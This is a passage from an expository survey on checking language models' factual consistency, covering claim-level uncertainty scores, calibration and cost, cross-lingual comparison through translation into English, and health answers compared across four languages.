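The researchers may also have weakened the method when they adapted it. Farquhar and colleagues used six questions per claim and included the claim itself when they grouped the answers. Bouchard and colleagues used one question per claim, and their formula compares only the new answers with one another. If the model originally wrote that Curie died in 1935 and then answered 1934 six times, the new answers would agree perfectly and the false claim would get a top score.

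Semantic entropy did much better in another recent comparison, *SeSE*, by Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025). On 7,407 claims by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, their long-form version of semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, against 0.61 to 0.65 for SelfCheckGPT. The paper's own method did best, at 0.81 to 0.86. It arranges a graph of claims and answers into nested groups and measures how hard it is for a random walk to reach each claim. The two comparisons used different models, claims and entailment judges, so it is hard to say why their rankings differ. However, Bouchard and colleagues' result does not rule out methods that ask questions in general.

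### Scoring the whole answer

Bouchard and colleagues scored each answer by averaging the scores of its claims, then correlated these averages with the share of each answer's claims that Wikipedia supported. On biographies, plain entailment had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.73, about the same as closeness. On the science and geography prompts, its correlation fell to between 0.09 and 0.50, while non-contradiction had a higher correlation for all five models, at 0.34 to 0.58.

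This reversal is surprising because plain entailment was better at ranking the individual claims. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that averaging may compound the errors in noisier claim scores. The reversal may also arise because some subjects offer more to write about. One accurate answer about a mountain might cover its geology and another its climbing history, and plain entailment would give both a low score although they do not conflict.

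Using the lowest claim score instead of the mean reduced the correlation by an average of 0.10 to 0.17. One doubtful claim is weak evidence about the accuracy of the other 24.

Averaging also treats claims as independent, although each claim a model generates can depend on the ones before it. A model that has wrongly described a politician as a doctor may then add a made-up medical school and hospital. *IUQ* (2026) therefore adjusts a claim's support according to how doubtful the preceding claims are.

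### Removing doubtful claims

Claim scores can also be used to edit an answer. In uncertainty-aware decoding, a program removes the claims that score below a threshold, and a language model writes a new answer from the rest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, setting the threshold at the median score raised the share of correct claims from 0.72 to about 0.90.

The filter removes half of the claims. Out of 100 claims, about 72 were correct before filtering, and about 45 of the 50 that remain are correct. The filter therefore deleted more true claims (roughly 27) than false ones (roughly 23). That may be worthwhile for medical advice but is less attractive for a biography, where the deleted facts may be the unusual ones that make it worth reading.

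Jiang and colleagues recover some content by choosing claims from several answers instead of one. This gives a better balance when the user wants a longer answer, although filtering a single answer can reach a higher peak accuracy. When they required 95% of the claims to be correct, their closeness score kept 70% more true claims than the best alternative.

Zhang and colleagues instead had the model refuse whole questions. When GPT-3.5 declined the 15% of biographies with the highest LUQ uncertainty, the average factual score of its answers rose from 68.3 to 75.0. This approach keeps the remaining answers complete but leaves some users without an answer.

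Filtering also hides the model's uncertainty. Bouchard and colleagues warn that a filtered answer can seem more confident while still containing errors. Their software therefore returns the filtered answer, the original answer, and the score of every claim.

### Why a score of 0.80 does not mean 80%

A scoring method is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it scores at 0.80 are true. Expected calibration error measures how far a method is from this. It groups claims with similar scores, takes the gap between each group's average score and its share of true claims, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For plain entailment, the error was 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on the other prompts, which is too large for the scores to be read as probabilities.

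Some graph scores were much further off. PageRank, which measures how often a random walk through the graph visits each point, had an error of 0.71 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies. The error is large because PageRank values add up to 1 across the whole graph, so with some 80 points the average is only about 0.01, while 72% of the claims were true. PageRank still ranked the claims fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77. A method can therefore help choose which claims to check first even if its scores are meaningless as probabilities.

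Because the scores are poorly calibrated, users have to choose a threshold from labelled examples. Bouchard and colleagues used claims by Llama 4 Maverick to test how well a threshold works when the subject or scoring method changes. With plain entailment, a threshold tuned on biographies gave an F1 score of 0.840 on other biographies, and one tuned on the science and geography prompts gave 0.812. A threshold tuned on closeness scores gave only 0.757 when applied to entailment scores. In this test, the threshold had to be retuned for a new scoring method, although changing the subject did little harm.

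### Cost and the number of samples

The main argument for testing claims against whole answers is that it takes much less computation than methods with similar accuracy. The table assumes an original answer with five sentences and 25 claims, plus ten resampled answers. The extra model calls include those used to write the resampled answers, but not the original.

| Method | Extra model calls | Entailment tests |
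|---|---|---|
| Sentence against whole answers | 10 | 50 |
| Sentence against closest sentence | 10 | 250 |
| Claim against whole answers | 11 | 250 |
| Graph | 31 | 750 |
| Claim against closest claim | 21 | 6,250 |

The last figure is 10 × 25 × 25, because every claim in the original is tested against every claim in each resampled answer. Bouchard and colleagues considered this too much computation and did not run it, so their results don't show whether matching claims would have worked better than matching sentences. A single pair of answers needs only 625 tests, so computation is less of an obstacle there.

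Asking one question per claim needs no resampled answers to the original prompt, but it takes 176 model calls: one to extract the claims, 25 to write the questions and 150 to answer them. The graph method uses extra calls to extract claims from every answer and then merge the lists. On one Nvidia T4 graphics card, the entailment tests for one model and one set of prompts took about 2.5 hours when testing claims against whole answers and 7.5 hours for the graph method, excluding text generation.

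Using fewer resampled answers saves both kinds of work. When claims were tested against whole answers, going from one resampled answer to three raised the AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, and going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. Comparing just two answers is equivalent to using one resampled answer, so it detects errors noticeably less well than using several.

Five answers may not be enough for every method. In Jiang and colleagues' biography test, using ten answers instead of five raised the AUROC of simple support counts by about 0.02 to 0.03, perhaps because ten yes-or-no verdicts produce fewer ties. Zhao and colleagues got their best long-form results with nine or ten answers.

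Even five extra answers per question require a lot of computation for a service that handles millions of questions. *SpanUQ* (2026) tries to avoid them with a small add-on network of about 25 million parameters. The network learns from the results of repeated sampling, which is needed only to prepare the training data, and then estimates the uncertainty of each claim in a single pass.

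## Comparing answers in thirty languages by translation into English

The methods described so far mostly compare answers in English, but a model may give different facts to someone who asks in English and someone who asks in Tamil. Gupta and colleagues test for this by translating every answer into English before comparing them. They also compare how much empathy a model shows in each language.

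### One question, two answers

Suppose we want to know whether a model gives the same account of Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, in English and in Tamil. The procedure has six steps:

1. The model answers the question in English.
2. A translation system translates the question into Tamil, and the same model answers it in Tamil.
3. The translation system translates the Tamil answer into English.
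4. An evaluator, which is another language model, extracts the factual claims from both English texts.
5. The evaluator tests each answer's claims against the other answer.
6. The harmonic mean of the two support scores gives the two-way consistency.

The evaluator receives only English text, so the same extraction and entailment prompts work for every language. But a translation error can look like an inconsistency in the model. If the translation of a Tamil answer drops a "not" or changes a date, the evaluator will find a contradiction that isn't in the original answers.

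Errors in translating the question are harder to notice. German, for example, has one word for biological inheritance, *Vererbung*, and another for an inheritance of money or property, *Erbschaft*. If "What are the laws of inheritance?" is translated with *Erbschaft*, the model will discuss wills rather than genetics. Even if the answer is accurate and perfectly translated back into English, the score will be close to zero.

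Gupta and colleagues use two answers about Mendel, one of 365 words and one of 85, to show why they test support in both directions. Suppose the longer answer makes 20 claims and the shorter one makes 5, all of which also appear in the longer one. The longer answer supports all 5 claims in the shorter one, for a score of 1.00. The shorter answer supports only 5 of the 20 claims in the longer one, for a score of 0.25, and the harmonic mean of the two scores is 0.40. The mean would be lower still if the shorter answer were vague, because the statement that Mendel "studied plants" does not entail that he crossed pea plants.

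### From 0.68 to 0.06

Gupta and colleagues gave 12 models 150 prompts in 30 languages and used an open-weight model as the evaluator. GPT-4o had the highest average consistency, 0.68, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, 0.32. The text of the paper's May 2025 version attributes the 0.68 to GPT-4o mini, but the results table lists the two models separately and gives GPT-4o mini 0.62.

The averages conceal large differences between languages. Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, averaged only 0.06 on the Dravidian languages, a family spoken mainly in southern India that includes Tamil and Telugu. Its developers probably had not designed it for these languages. *Aya Expanse* (2024), the paper introducing the model, reports an evaluation in 23 languages, and the *Aya 23 technical report* lists the 23 languages of the previous version, none of them Dravidian.

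A score that low may also mean that many of the answers were barely usable. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) met this problem in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, when they asked Llama 3, Aya 23 and Qwen2 models for biographies in 19 languages. The models rarely answered in Javanese or Malay, and the Llama models often wrote Japanese in Roman letters. The researchers therefore checked the language of every answer and left out those in the wrong language or with fewer than 20 distinct words before scoring any facts.

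Whether to leave out unusable answers depends on the purpose of the comparison. A user who asks in Telugu and gets gibberish has received a worse answer than an English speaker. But an average that includes these failures does not show whether the model gives different facts in languages it can write. Reporting the share of unusable answers alongside the consistency of the rest would separate the two problems.

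All the models named here are now old, but the same languages remain difficult for some newer ones. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B on algorithmic tasks in English and six other languages. Tamil and Telugu generally had the largest gaps from English. The models scored close to 100% in every language on the easiest versions of the tasks, and gaps appeared only as the tasks became more complex. These tasks involve following a procedure rather than recalling facts, so we can't infer from the results how today's models would score on the consistency test.

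### Translating English answers out and back

To find out how much of the inconsistency comes from the method itself, Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into other languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. The content should be the same, so a perfect method would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.94.

The missing 0.06 to 0.14 comes from errors in translation, extraction and entailment combined. Translation probably doesn't account for all of it. When Chataigner and colleagues used Mistral 7B to check English Wikipedia biographies against themselves, the scores were usually only 90% to 100%. No translation was involved, so the evaluator must have rejected some claims that were plainly in the text.

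As a rough correction, we can divide a model's score by the score for identical content. This raises GPT-4o's score from 0.68 to between 0.72 and 0.79, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.32 to between 0.34 and 0.37. Errors in the method therefore do not seem to explain most of the inconsistency, provided they are about as common on real answers as in the check.

The translation errors in the check may well differ from those in the real procedure. The check starts with fluent English, whereas a weak model's Telugu may be ungrammatical or ambiguous, and so harder to translate. A literal translation from English is also easier to turn back into English than a sentence composed in Telugu. However, the check exaggerates the errors in one respect, because it translates each answer twice and the real procedure translates it only once.

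A more serious limitation is that the check uses only pairs of texts that ought to agree. An evaluator that accepted every claim, whatever the other answer said, would score a perfect 1.00. The check therefore measures how often the method misses agreement, but not how often it misses a contradiction or an omission. The 0.06 for Aya Expanse 8B is some evidence that the evaluator rejects unsupported claims, because one that accepted claims freely could not have given such a low score. But claims from garbled or irrelevant answers are easy to reject, and a wrong year in an otherwise matching biography would be harder to catch.

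*Multi-FAct* (2024) includes a check that covers both kinds of error. It extends FActScore to other languages and, like the method of Gupta and colleagues, relies on translation into English. The check used the human-labelled English biographies from the original FActScore experiment, which GPT-4 translated into eight languages. The system then translated them back with GPT-3.5 and scored them. These scores correlated with the human labels about as well as the scores for the English originals did. Because many of the facts in the biographies were unsupported, an evaluator that accepted everything would have done badly.

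### What the native speakers checked

Gupta and colleagues also asked native speakers to rate how faithfully the translations conveyed the original meaning. The average rating was 4.26 out of 5, which suggests that the translations were mostly faithful.

However, the speakers rated snippets of one to four sentences rather than whole answers, so their ratings don't measure whether a translation uses the same term for a concept throughout, or whether a pronoun in the fifth paragraph still refers to the right person. Translations with a high average rating can also contain the small errors that matter most to a factual comparison. A translation that reads well and changes only a year might reasonably get a 4, but the wrong year turns an agreement between two answers into a contradiction.

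The ratings also apply only to translation. Gupta and colleagues report no human check of the extracted claims or of the evaluator's verdicts on real pairs of answers. This is the biggest gap in their evidence, because claims from real pairs are often partly supported or differ in how specific they are. The out-and-back check contains few such cases. A direct check would be fairly simple. Bilingual readers could mark which claims in a sample of answers the other answer supports, and the researchers could compare the readers' decisions with the evaluator's.

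Other work has tried to separate the quality of an answer from the effects of translating and judging it. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that a language model judge gave lower ratings to answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than to those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To test whether the judge simply preferred English text, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still got higher ratings, even though the judge read them in Hindi. This points to a real difference in the answers, but it does not show which facts differed.

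*XLGoBench* has a similar control for its prompts. Its developers took the prompts in the languages where Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did worst, translated them back into English, and compared the models' results on the back-translated and original English prompts. They concluded that translation errors did not cause the performance gaps between languages. The same control would suit the first translation in the consistency test, where a mistranslated question can ruin the comparison before the model answers.

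Machine translation is probably more reliable for some languages than for others. A study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* translated test data for four tasks into 198 languages and concluded that the approach is useful but "not yet a fully reliable method" for evaluating multilingual models. Applying a single correction to all thirty languages is therefore risky, and each language needs its own round-trip translation score.

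### How length limits the score

The Mendel example shows that a short answer cannot get a high two-way score against a long one. If r is the number of claims in the shorter answer divided by the number in the longer one, and no claim supports more than one claim on the other side, the highest possible score is

C = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

| Claims in the shorter answer, as a share of the longer one's | Highest possible two-way consistency |
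|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.18 |

GPT-4o's average of 0.68 could therefore reflect very different situations. We would see about the same score if the answers in other languages made half as many claims as the English ones and agreed with them completely, or if the answers were equally long and about a third of the claims in each had no support in the other. In the first case, users of other languages get less information, and in the second they get different information, some of which may be wrong.

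Answer length varies with language. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) put 54 school-level questions to Llama 3.1 in 12 languages and found that the 70B model gave shorter answers in languages with fewer speakers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) found longer answers in languages that are well represented online. Models therefore produced more hallucinated text in those languages, but the rate per unit of length was not related to how much text the language has online. A longer English answer may thus contain more false claims than a short Swahili one, and the Swahili answer then loses points in a two-way comparison for leaving them out.

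English answers are not always the longest, though. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude answered 12 sets of matching prompts three times in each of six languages. French answers averaged 266 words, English 213 and German 205.

Word counts can also mislead. According to *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), Norwegian answers to Norwegian prompts were 20% shorter than English answers in words but 31% longer in tokens, because tokenizers designed mainly for English split Norwegian words into more pieces. Neither figure measures how many facts an answer contains. The two-way score depends on the number of claims the evaluator extracts after translation, so that number is worth reporting with the score.

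Making the shorter answer longer would raise the limit in the table, but not necessarily the score. Jafari and colleagues compared English answers with reference facts from retrieved documents. On LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact and covered 44.4% of the facts. GPT-4o mini made 5.2 claims per fact and covered 42.6%. The documents supported 28.6% of Gemini's claims and 38.6% of GPT-4o mini's, so most of Gemini's extra claims were unsupported.

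Chataigner and colleagues measured support in only one direction and used FActScore's optional penalty for answers with fewer than ten facts. Without the penalty, an answer with a single correct fact would score 100%. But ten is arbitrary, and some questions need only three facts. The harmonic mean uses the other answer as the standard instead of a fixed number. This works well only if the other answer is a sensible length.

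Another option is to keep the scores separate. In *Cross-Examination Framework*, Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026) generate questions from each of two texts, answer them using the other text, and report separate scores for coverage, conformity and consistency. A comparison of answers in two languages could similarly report both support scores and the contradiction rate. A low support score for the English claims and a high one for the Tamil claims would indicate that the answers differ mainly because the Tamil one leaves things out. If both scores were low, the answers would have different content.

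Even then, the scores do not show whether an omission matters. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) gives the example of an answer that presents only one side of a question when the sources conflict. Every claim in the answer may be supported, and it may omit only a few claims from the other side, but those claims would change a reader's mind.

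### English as the reference

Gupta and colleagues compare each language only with English, so they leave out most of the 435 possible pairs among the thirty languages. The two-way score itself does not favour English, since swapping the two answers leaves the harmonic mean unchanged.

Comparing each answer with the English one reveals little about how well the other answers agree with each other. Suppose the English answer makes ten claims, the Hindi answer makes only the first five and the Tamil answer makes only the last five. Both score 0.67 against English, but they have no claims in common, so their score against each other is zero. In *MuBench* (2025), a set of tests in 61 languages, models' answers were generally more consistent between English and another language than across all pairs of languages. An average of scores against English probably overstates a model's consistency for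 someone who uses Hindi and Tamil.

English is also an imperfect standard for what an answer should contain. When Chataigner and colleagues translated Wikipedia biographies from other languages into English and checked them against the English pages, the scores were much lower than when they checked the English pages against themselves. Part of the difference may come from translation, but Wikipedia's editors also write about different things in different languages. A model trained on these pages could give two accurate accounts of the same person that emphasise different parts of their life, and these differences would lower the two-way score as if they were inconsistencies.

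If the English answer is wrong and the Tamil one is right, the score falls just as it would if the Tamil answer were the wrong one. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a measure that depends on direction, the share of claims a model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in another language. This measure requires knowing which claims are true, whereas the method of Gupta and colleagues works without known correct answers.

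Some answers should differ between languages. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) separates questions that have the same answer everywhere from those that depend on culture or place. If someone asks which number to call in an emergency, a sensible answer in Hindi would give India's 112, while an English answer might give the American 911. A consistency check would report a contradiction even though both answers are useful. But the language of a question is only a weak clue to where the user is. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* that a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Oaxaca or Buenos Aires.

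## Health answers in four languages: are facts the core of an answer?

Two-way scores across languages treat each answer as a list of factual claims, which relies heavily on the core-content assumption. Health questions are a good test of that assumption because a warning can matter to a patient as much as any fact. In *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared answers in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. They divided each answer into parts by function rather than into claims, so their results show which parts change with the language.

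### Splitting answers by function

The questions came from HealthFC, a dataset of 750 health questions in English and German. One asks whether stopping denosumab, an osteoporosis drug, raises the risk of spinal fractures. The researchers kept 426 questions in eleven medical categories and translated them into Turkish and Chinese with Google Translate. Native speakers reviewed 50 translations in each language and judged 84% of the Turkish and 98% of the Chinese ones satisfactory.

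Four models answered the questions: GPT-4o, the continuously updated version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, Llama 3 70B and Command R+. GPT-4o then processed all the answers with two prompts. The parsing prompt sorts the text of an answer into five parts:

- The summary answers the question directly.
- Benefits and outcomes are the good effects of a treatment or habit.
- Guidelines and evidence are the research or official recommendations behind the answer.
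- Individual caveats explain how the answer may differ from person to person.
- Professional advice tells the reader to see a doctor or follow public health recommendations.

The comparison prompt contains one part of the English answer and the same part of the answer in another language, and each pair gets one of four labels. "Consistent" means the two parts fully agree. "Partially consistent" means they overlap but also contain some irrelevant or contradictory content. The other two labels are "contradict" and "irrelevant", and "irrelevant" covers both parts on different topics and empty parts.

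This method keeps instructions that a strict claim extractor would discard, such as "Talk to your doctor before you stop the treatment", which falls under professional advice. GPT-4o also reads the answers in their original languages, which avoids errors from translating them into English.

The results are less precise, though. Each pair of parts gets one label however many statements it contains, so we can't tell how many agree. The label also has no direction. If an English answer cites three studies and the German one cites none, "partially consistent" doesn't show which answer has less content, whereas a support score in each direction would.

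### Summaries mostly agree and caveats mostly don't

The table shows how often GPT-4o judged each part inconsistent with the English answer. The language columns are averages over the four models, and the last column gives the lowest and highest figures for any model and language.

| Part of the answer | Chinese | Turkish | German | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 28% | 28% | 23% | 15–38% |
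| Benefits and outcomes | 49% | 54% | 42% | 31–63% |
| Guidelines and evidence | 58% | 63% | 54% | 38–78% |
| Individual caveats | 73% | 77% | 68% | 60–86% |
| Professional advice | 59% | 67% | 61% | 43–83% |

The summary was the most consistent part of the answer for every model and language, and the caveats were the least consistent in 10 of the 12 model-language combinations. Averaged over all five parts, the two OpenAI models were inconsistent in 40% to 48% of cases, compared with 58% to 68% for Llama 3 and Command R+. GPT-4o may have judged its own answers leniently, but the experiment doesn't test this.

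The paper's text describes the consistent parts as "mainly related to individual considerations, public health, or professional advice", but in its table, caveats and advice are among the least consistent parts in all three languages. "Consistent" is probably a slip for "inconsistent", since the preceding sentence reports significant inconsistencies outside the summary.

A claim-by-claim check would also find some of the differences. An English answer said that glacier milk powder is not a proven remedy for hangovers, while the Turkish answer said that it can relieve the symptoms. Others are less clear. One English answer said that three to four cups of coffee a day do not raise the risk of heart disease, and the Chinese one said that one to two cups may be good for the heart. Both statements could be true, so an NLI test should label them neutral, but two readers would get different ideas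 of how much coffee is moderate.

### What the labels can't tell us

Schlicht and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against their own on 50 answers per language, or about 250 parts. They measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.71 for Chinese, 0.66 for Turkish and 0.50 for German. The parsing prompt had also scored lowest on German in a small test, with 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.4 for English and Turkish and 9.4 for Chinese.

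They reached these figures only after merging "partially consistent", "contradict" and "irrelevant" into one label, "inconsistent". GPT-4o and the human annotators had often disagreed about which label applied. The table therefore can't show how often the answers contradicted each other, because an answer that leaves out a caveat counts the same as one that denies it.

An earlier experiment, *Better to Ask in English* (2023), did count contradictions separately. It compared GPT-3.5's answers with reference answers from the HealthQA dataset, and an automatic check found 3 contradictory answers in English, 5 in Spanish, 14 in Chinese and 47 in Hindi.

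Missing parts explain only some of the inconsistency. Llama 3's Turkish answers had the most gaps, with no caveats for 44 of the 426 questions, and its English answers lacked them for 28. Even if these were all different questions, they would account for only 72 of the 362 questions with inconsistent caveats.

Length may explain more of the gap in consistency between summaries and caveats. Suppose every statement has a 90% chance of matching the other answer. A summary with one statement will then be inconsistent 10% of the time, but a part with six statements will contain at least one mismatch 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). Caveats could therefore look much less consistent than summaries even if each statement were equally reliable.

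Schlicht and colleagues also report no comparison between two English answers to the same question. Caveats are partly optional, and a model might include different ones each time it answers, even in the same language. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 60% to 86% comes from the change of language.

Even so, the results matter for the core-content assumption, because the verdict on consistency depends on which part of an answer is treated as its core. Someone who considers the summary to be the core would conclude that these models were mostly consistent across languages, while someone who cares about the caveats would conclude that they were mostly inconsistent.

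### The case for comparing facts

Evidence can settle whether an answer's factual claims are true, but there is no similar test for its other contents, such as whether it has the right tone. Factual errors can also do direct harm, for example if an answer gives the wrong dose or denies that two drugs interact.

Medical advice usually depends on facts. The English and Turkish answers about denosumab both say that bone loss speeds up after stopping the drug, which raises the risk of fractures, and both recommend switching to another drug, such as a bisphosphonate. Two answers that agree on the risk and its cause are unlikely to give opposite advice about it. The English answer also words its advice as a factual claim, that doctors generally recommend another drug, so an extractor would keep it.

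Dividing answers by function is also hard to do reliably. Schlicht and colleagues adapted their five parts from *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (Xu, Li and Choi, 2022), in which linguistics students assigned one of six roles to each sentence of an answer. The students' agreement was only 0.44 on the kappa scale. They often disagreed about whether a sentence belonged to the main message or merely elaborated on it, and whether it answered the question or gave background. For sentences written by a language model from 2021, agreement fell to 0.31. Deciding whether a sentence is essential seems even harder than deciding whether it states a fact.

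### Advice that extractors lose

The assumption fails if essential content is not factual, and medical answers contain a good deal of such content. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) tested claim extractors on 300 answers from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to questions. Llama 3.1 405B had rewritten the doctors' replies to explain difficult terms and add sympathy. Many sentences were instructions, suggestions or conditional advice, such as calling a doctor if the pain gets worse.

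VeriScore, an alternative to Claimify, found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers and averaged 3.9 claims per answer. FActScore's extractor averaged 28.6, but many of its claims distorted the original. For example, one answer included a sentence saying that the patient's doctors may recommend a specialist if certain tests are rare or uncommon, and the extractor split it into separate claims, including "The tests are rare." The researchers examined the claims from three answers and found that 14 of FActScore's 75 were valid, compared with 9 of VeriScore's 10.

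Huang and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-4o mini that keeps conditions attached to claims and turns instructions into statements. "Take ibuprofen for your pain" might become a claim that ibuprofen is a treatment for pain, which a checker can compare with medical literature. This prompt produced 13.6 claims per answer, and 28 of the 39 claims they examined were valid.

Rewriting advice as fact can still remove the advice. Someone on Yahoo! Answers mentioned starvation and laxatives as quick ways to lose weight and advised against them. One claim the new prompt extracted was "Using laxatives is mentioned as a method for weight loss." An answer that recommended laxatives would entail this claim too, so a consistency check could count opposite advice as agreement.

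In *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), doctors decided what an answer must contain. They wrote answers to 201 real questions from patients and, with suggestions from GPT-4, split them into 1,589 statements. They marked 892 statements "Must Have", meaning crucial to tell the patient, and the other 697 "Nice to Have". The statements can include advice as well as facts. Manes and colleagues say, for example, that a good answer about muscle pain may tell the patient to seek medical attention for numbness or tingling.

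An NLI test then uses a model's answer as the premise and each of the doctors' statements as a hypothesis. The main score is

Comprehensiveness = (number of "Must Have" statements that the model's answer entails) ÷ (number of "Must Have" statements)

This support score for the doctors' answer excludes the less important statements. A separate measure counts how many statements, including the less important ones, the model's answer contradicts, so that contradictions are distinguished from omissions.

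The doctors also avoided splitting statements whose parts depend on each other. One answer recommended treating high blood pressure in people with diabetes using either of two types of drug, ACE inhibitors or ARBs, but not both. Splitting this into one claim per drug would lose the warning against combining them, so an answer that recommended both would appear consistent.

K-QA shows that claim-by-claim comparison can include advice if the extraction rules allow it. But doctors spent about 400 hours writing the answers and another 50 splitting and rating them, and someone comparing two models' answers to a new question has no such reference. Agreement with doctors' statements is also only indirect evidence of what helps patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,298 people in the UK and found that participants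 were better off using online searches or their own judgement than using language models that did well on medical benchmarks.

### Facts that are not the core

The assumption also fails if many of an answer's facts are not essential. Xu and colleagues labelled 3,916 sentences of human-written answers from Reddit, Wikipedia and the WebGPT project. Depending on the source, 56% to 63% of the sentences answered the question or summarised the answer. Most of the rest gave background or examples. One answer about the difference between mandi and kabsa, two Arab dishes, also described a way of grilling meat on hot stones. A claim extractor would keep that description, although the answer would be complete without it.

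A support score gives such details the same weight as the answer itself. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects factuality scores. GPT-4o wrote paragraph-length answers to 6,733 questions, then made two altered copies of each. One copy left out the most important information, and the other made it false. For example, in the answer to a question about Geronimo's tribe, the false copy changed him from an Apache leader to a Sioux leader.

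GPT-4o also labelled each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important for the question. The table gives the results as percentages for questions with a single correct answer. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the sources support, and recall is the share of reference facts that the answer contains.

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
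| Precision, all claims | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, all reference facts | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Recall, vital reference facts only | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

Ordinary precision fell by only six points when the answer to the question was wrong, and did not fall at all when it was missing. The scores for vital claims and facts fell much more, but precision did not detect omissions even when it counted only vital claims.

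The same problem affects consistency. The original answers to these questions averaged about 22 claims. If two answers of that length share 21 claims and contradict each other only on the one that answers the question, both support scores are 21 ÷ 22 = 0.95.

Weighting the claims would lower the score:

Weighted support = (total weight of A's claims that B entails) ÷ (total weight of A's claims)

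If the key claim has a weight of 3 and the other 21 have a weight of 1, the score is 21 ÷ 24 = 0.88. If the key claim has a weight of 10, the score is 21 ÷ 31 = 0.68. We can't determine the right weight from the answers, and Wanner and colleagues leave the choice of weights open.

Importance labels helped much less with open-ended requests, such as those for a biography. When the key fact was wrong, precision fell by 7 points on vital claims and 5 points on all claims. GPT-4o had labelled 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer as vital, so one error still had little effect on precision. Those labels may be reasonable, since it is unclear whether someone's birthplace matters more than their occupation. Many of the HealthFC questions probably resemble the single-answer requests, since they ask whether a treatment works or a risk exists.

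Another way to set the weights is to ask several models the same question. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives a claim more weight if more of the reference models mention it. This avoids asking a model to rate importance directly, but an important warning that only one model gave would get a low weight. This method would be particularly poor for judging caveats, on which answers often differ.

People and models agree only moderately about which statements are essential. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), a medical student and GPT-4o each sorted 293 statements from exam explanations into essential and optional. They agreed on 80.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.55.

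A filter can make mistakes more often when it removes claims than when it keeps them. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a language model that removed irrelevant claims before scoring. Human annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. A filter with this error rate would remove many relevant claims, and in a health answer some of them could be caveats.

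### Should medical answers be the same in every language?

A low consistency score is a problem only if the answers ought to agree. Answers about how a drug works should agree, but medical practice varies between countries. Bui and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis. US guidelines base estimates of fracture risk on bone density and a tool with about 10 variables, while the tool used in German-speaking countries uses about 50 variables besides bone density, sex and age. English and German answers that each followed local guidelines would differ on how to estimate the risk, and both could be correct.

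Bui and colleagues also surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the US who worked in medicine, anthropology or natural language processing (NLP, the field that develops language models). They had to choose between two opinions. One was that the language of a medical question should not affect the answer, which should depend only on current scientific knowledge. The other was that the answer should refer to medical practice in the culture the language belongs to.

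Among medical respondents, 57% in the US preferred adapting the answer, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. The US figure comes from only 53 people and does not differ significantly from an even split, though the difference between the US and Germany is significant. Not all of these respondents were doctors, since 13 of the 53 Americans gave high school or vocational training as their highest qualification. NLP respondents were also divided, with 61% on average preferring consistency. In every country, at least 75% of anthropologists preferred adaptation.

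The survey doesn't show which parts of an answer people want adapted, because the question didn't separate medical content from how a model communicates it. Some participants made this distinction in their comments. The most common theme, and the main point of 13 of the 44 relevant comments, was that the content should stay the same while the wording could suit the reader. People who hold this view could accept a claim-by-claim check if it ignores differences in tone. Those who want answers to follow local medical practice would need a check that allows some facts and recommendations to differ.

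Language models would be poor substitutes for these respondents. Bui and colleagues gave the same question to 11 open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and told them to answer as professionals from each country. Answering as medical professionals, the models chose consistency 84% of the time, compared with a human average of 54%. They also did not reproduce the difference between the US and Germany.

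## Comparing answers from different models, and what agreement says about truth

SelfCheckGPT and other methods that compare a model's answers with each other miss mistakes that the model repeats every time. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) calls such mistakes persistent errors if they recur however the prompt is worded, and distinguishes them from guesses that change with the prompt. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), over 68% of one class of errors persisted across ten resampled answers. Among answers to which Mistral 7B and Qwen 8B gave a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between resampled answers was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong (AUROC 0.54 and 0.52, respectively).

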